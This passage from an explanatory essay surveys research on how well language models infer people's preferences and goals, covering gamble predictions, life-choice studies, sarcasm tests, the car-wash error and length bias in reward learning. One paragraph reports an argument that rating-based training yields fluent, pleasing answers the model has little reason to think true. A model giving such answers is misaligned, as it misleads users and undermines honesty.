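When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before predicting people's choices between gambles, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with the rule of always taking the gamble with the higher average payout. People's real choices correlated only 0.48 with that rule and 0.61 with GPT-4o's predictions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to predict monkeys' choices, its answers came closer to what people had chosen.

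In a second task, the models had to infer what someone likes. Someone who takes one sweet when she could have had two others probably likes that sweet a lot. The task used 47 choices of this kind, which human observers had already ranked by how strongly each one suggested a liking for a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking correlated with theirs at 0.97, or at 0.87 when the choices were between electric shocks.

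So GPT-4o interpreted choices much as people do, although it was poor at predicting them. Liu and colleagues explain that people, like the model, expect others to be more rational than they really are. A model can therefore interpret choices the way we do and make the same mistake. Suppose someone pays $2 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000, which is worth $1 on average. An interpreter who assumes she understands the odds may conclude that she enjoys gambling and suggest a casino. But if she is overestimating a small chance, she just wants money, and explaining the odds would help her more.

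A model needs to recognise such errors as errors, as well as know that people make them. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) argues that language models misread people's preferences from their behaviour and keep copying a bias even when the text labels it as a bias. A model with this fault would treat the overestimated chance as part of what the gambler wants.

Newer models don't always assume that people are perfectly rational. Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, tested 28 models on a game in which each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average wins. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the others to do the same, they would all pick 0. In the study, 21 of the models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, clearly distinguished between opponents, typically guessing 20 against people and 0 against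 other AI models. People most often guess between about 22 and 33, and if they average 30, the winning number is 20. But experimenters have used this game for decades, so the models may have learned how people play it from published results.

*Strategizing with AI* (2025) reports less success in the same kind of game. According to HSE University's *AI Overestimates How Smart People Are, According to HSE Economists*, models including ChatGPT and Claude often lost because they overestimated how logical their opponents were, whether they were playing first-year students or experienced scientists. The models weren't perfectly logical themselves, since none of them consistently chose 0 in games with only two players. The lower number always wins those games, so 0 is the best choice whatever the other player does.

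A model can also make humanlike choices for different reasons. In *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the expensive product when the question presented the purchase as an indulgence rather than as practical. People shift in the same direction, and the researchers tested the theory that this is because an indulgent mood makes people care more about quality and less about price.

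The researchers could measure these two changes in ten of the models, and both occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and type of cue. An interpreter that used one of these models as its planner might therefore predict today's purchase correctly but misjudge how the buyer would respond to a higher price. The researchers compared the models with a theory and earlier findings about people, but didn't ask people the same questions.

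### Preferences nobody had published

A model might do well in tests like these only because it has read the results of similar experiments. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, avoided this problem by questioning GPT-5.4 before they published the human answers. About 2,900 Americans read pairs of life stories and said which life they would prefer for themselves. The researchers wrote 28 basic stories and randomly varied income, age at death and other details, such as whether the person's work was hard. GPT-5.4 then faced the same choices, nearly 30,000 in all.

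| | Two people | GPT-5.4, answering directly | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with a random person about the same pair | 61% | about 66% | about 68% |
| Estimated share of pairs in which it chose the life most people prefer | – | 86% | 92% |

So GPT-5.4 was a better guide to a stranger's choice than another person was. One reason is that people are inconsistent. When they saw the same pair again four weeks later, they made the same choice only 74% of the time. People also differ, and the researchers estimate that on average a fifth of them really prefer the life that the majority rejects. The figures in the second row allow for both inconsistency and real differences, but have standard errors of about 12 percentage points.

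The researchers also calculated how much income people would give up for a longer life or easier work. GPT-5.4's trade-offs were within 50% of people's when it answered directly. When it reasoned first, it predicted choices better, but its trade-offs differed from people's by 50% to 150%. Its direct answers also favoured whichever story came second, while people slightly favoured the first, and its bias was about five times as strong as theirs.

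Even so, this is good evidence that a language model can learn from text what people tend to want, including trade-offs that no one has published. It is much weaker evidence that a model can tell what a particular person wants. Giving GPT-5.4 each person's age, gender and family situation did not improve the results much, and neither did adding their answers to eight questions about their attitudes. Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) found a related limitation in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, in which people and five models chose their own goals in a learning task. Different runs of the same model varied little, while people differed from one another.

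Abdel Haq and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may have reproduced people's biases along with their preferences. Its agreement with people's choices couldn't reveal whether it had. A model like this could give Ada's interpreter good starting odds, based on what most people who bring soup want.

### Irony and unstated goals

People don't always say what they mean or mention everything they want. *CEI* (Chun, Sussman and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 300 short scenes involving sarcasm, strategic politeness, passive aggression, mixed signals or changing the subject. In one scene, a speaker whose sibling is about to skip dinner duty again says, "Oh, it's fine, go ahead and go". The models had to identify which of eight emotions the speaker felt.

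The best model chose the expected emotion in 25% of scenes, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The models did worst on sarcasm, at 15%, even though human readers agreed more about sarcasm than about anything else in the test. This suggests the models were missing clues that people use.

The test probably makes the models look worse than they are. It counted answers in the wrong format as mistakes, which affected 37% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers and 28% of GPT-5-mini's in the basic version of the test. The expected answers are also uncertain, since they came from only three students per scene. The three who read about the dinner chose sadness, surprise and joy. The reported majority agreement among the students was 54%, but even the answers they agreed on couldn't be checked against what the speakers felt, because the speakers were invented.

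Models can also misunderstand a sincere request. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) traces a well-known example to a social media post. The poster told four AI assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. All four told him to walk, which would leave the car at home.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) looked for the cause by changing parts of the question. Six of seven models preferred walking in every version of the basic question. Hiding the distance moved every model towards driving, while changing the stated goal had smaller and less consistent effects. The models seem to have relied on a rule of thumb that people walk short distances. The user had stated his goal, but the models failed to work out what it required. A later system may well get this question right, especially now that it is famous,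 and still make the same kind of mistake about a less familiar errand.

When a request leaves out part of the goal, it may be sensible to ask about it. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) give the example of a customer who tells a bank's chatbot to pay his rent. He expects it to use his credit card at the end of the month, but it pays immediately from his current account and leaves him overdrawn.

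They turned this kind of misunderstanding into 500 planning puzzles. A model was given some of a person's goals and the plan the person expected the machine to follow, and had to list all the goals. The plan was a clue to the missing goals, but the person had false beliefs about the machine's situation. In puzzles about rovers, Qwen3.5-27B identified 88% of the goals but got the whole list right only 52% of the time. In puzzles about satellites, it identified 74% of the goals and got the whole list right 12% of the time. Missing even one goal could lead a helper to make a mistake such as overdrawing the account.

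None of the models asked questions unprompted, though they had been told to name the goals. When told to ask questions first, they did much better on some types of puzzle. Another language model, which had access to the goals and no reason to mislead anyone, answered their questions.

### What a rating means

Developers also give language models an interpretive rule when they train them on human ratings. A common method is the one described earlier for clips of behaviour, with two written answers, A and B, in place of the clips. For a reward function r, it assumes that

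chance of preferring A = 1/(1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

This applies the same noisily rational planner to rating. If 73% of raters prefer the longer of two answers, the formula gives the longer one about 1 more unit of reward. The result is the same whether raters enjoy reading, take length as a sign of care, or didn't notice that the second half was padding. More raters would make the figure more precise but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

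Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, show how this can go wrong. They analysed data from 1,396 people who first said how much they cared about qualities such as factual accuracy, creativity and safety, and then rated 29,347 answers from 21 models on a 100-point scale. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature the researchers measured, although the survey hadn't asked about it. Among answers to the same question, those one standard deviation longer were rated about 5.6 points higher.

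Raters also judged longer answers to be more factual. But they judged answers with more names and numbers for their length, a rough measure of information density, to be hardly more factual. So people may have wanted information and taken length as a sign of it. If so, a program that learns to favour length for its own sake confuses a means with an end, like the assistant that thinks Alice enjoys vegetables. Chen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which programs trained to imitate human judgments came to favour longer answers. They also cite evidence that people judge assertive answers to be more factual than they are, which is a clearer mistake because someone can check the facts.

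Not all of the preference for length was a mistake. At least 24% of people asked for a longer or more detailed answer at some point, and at least 7% asked for a shorter one. Those who asked for shorter answers gave length less weight when rating their other conversations. For someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations, the estimated reduction is about 6 points, enough to cancel the usual advantage of a longer answer. A program that learns one reward function from everyone's ratings would still give this person long answers.

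Grice expected cooperative speakers to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that training on ratings redefines these standards in terms of what satisfies the user, so a fluent, pleasing answer can count as good even when the model has little reason to think it true. Raters who checked every claim would weaken this effect, but the model would still be learning what they approved of.

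What users say they want doesn't always predict their choices. *DRACULA* (2026) tested suggestions for what an AI research assistant should do next. Users selected 86% of the suggestions that were based on their earlier choices and 74% of those based on their stated preferences. This result favours past choices, but the test also used choices to decide which suggestions were good.

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which that standard could mislead. A student wants to learn a subject but keeps asking for direct answers. A system that learns from her requests will keep giving her answers, although hints might teach her more. Her requests may be lapses from her stated aim, or she may have stated that aim because she felt she ought to. Her conversations alone don't determine which is right, and a developer who decides to follow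 either the aim or the requests has made a normative assumption.

### How far a shared interpretation goes

Some people think the problem of inferring goals is solved in practice, because language models now interpret people much as we do. They have a good case when it comes to ordinary life, where people mostly get by without proving their assumptions about one another. A model that ranks people's likes almost exactly as human observers do, and predicts a stranger's preferred life better than another stranger can, seems to have learned many of the same assumptions. Its failures with car washes and sarcasm don't count heavily against this view, because people can recognise those mistakes and developers can train better models.

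The case is weaker where human writing gives little guidance. The life stories in Abdel Haq and colleagues' test described jobs, marriages, hobbies and illnesses, which people have written about extensively. No writer has lived for 500 years or taken a drug that makes people permanently content. Novelists have imagined such lives, but a model that predicts what novelists would say hasn't necessarily learned what people would want after thinking carefully or trying such a life. Agreement between models, or between a model and the people it learned from, is also weak evidence here, because they share a source. Nobody has yet shown that the shared interpretation extends correctly to such cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could without an independent way to find out what people want.

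Even if it does, Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still holds, because a language model gets its assumptions from what other people have written about one another, not from the behaviour of the person it is interpreting. If writers are usually right about one another's motives, more text could improve a model's estimate of how rare whimsical people are, but it wouldn't show whether Ada is whimsical.
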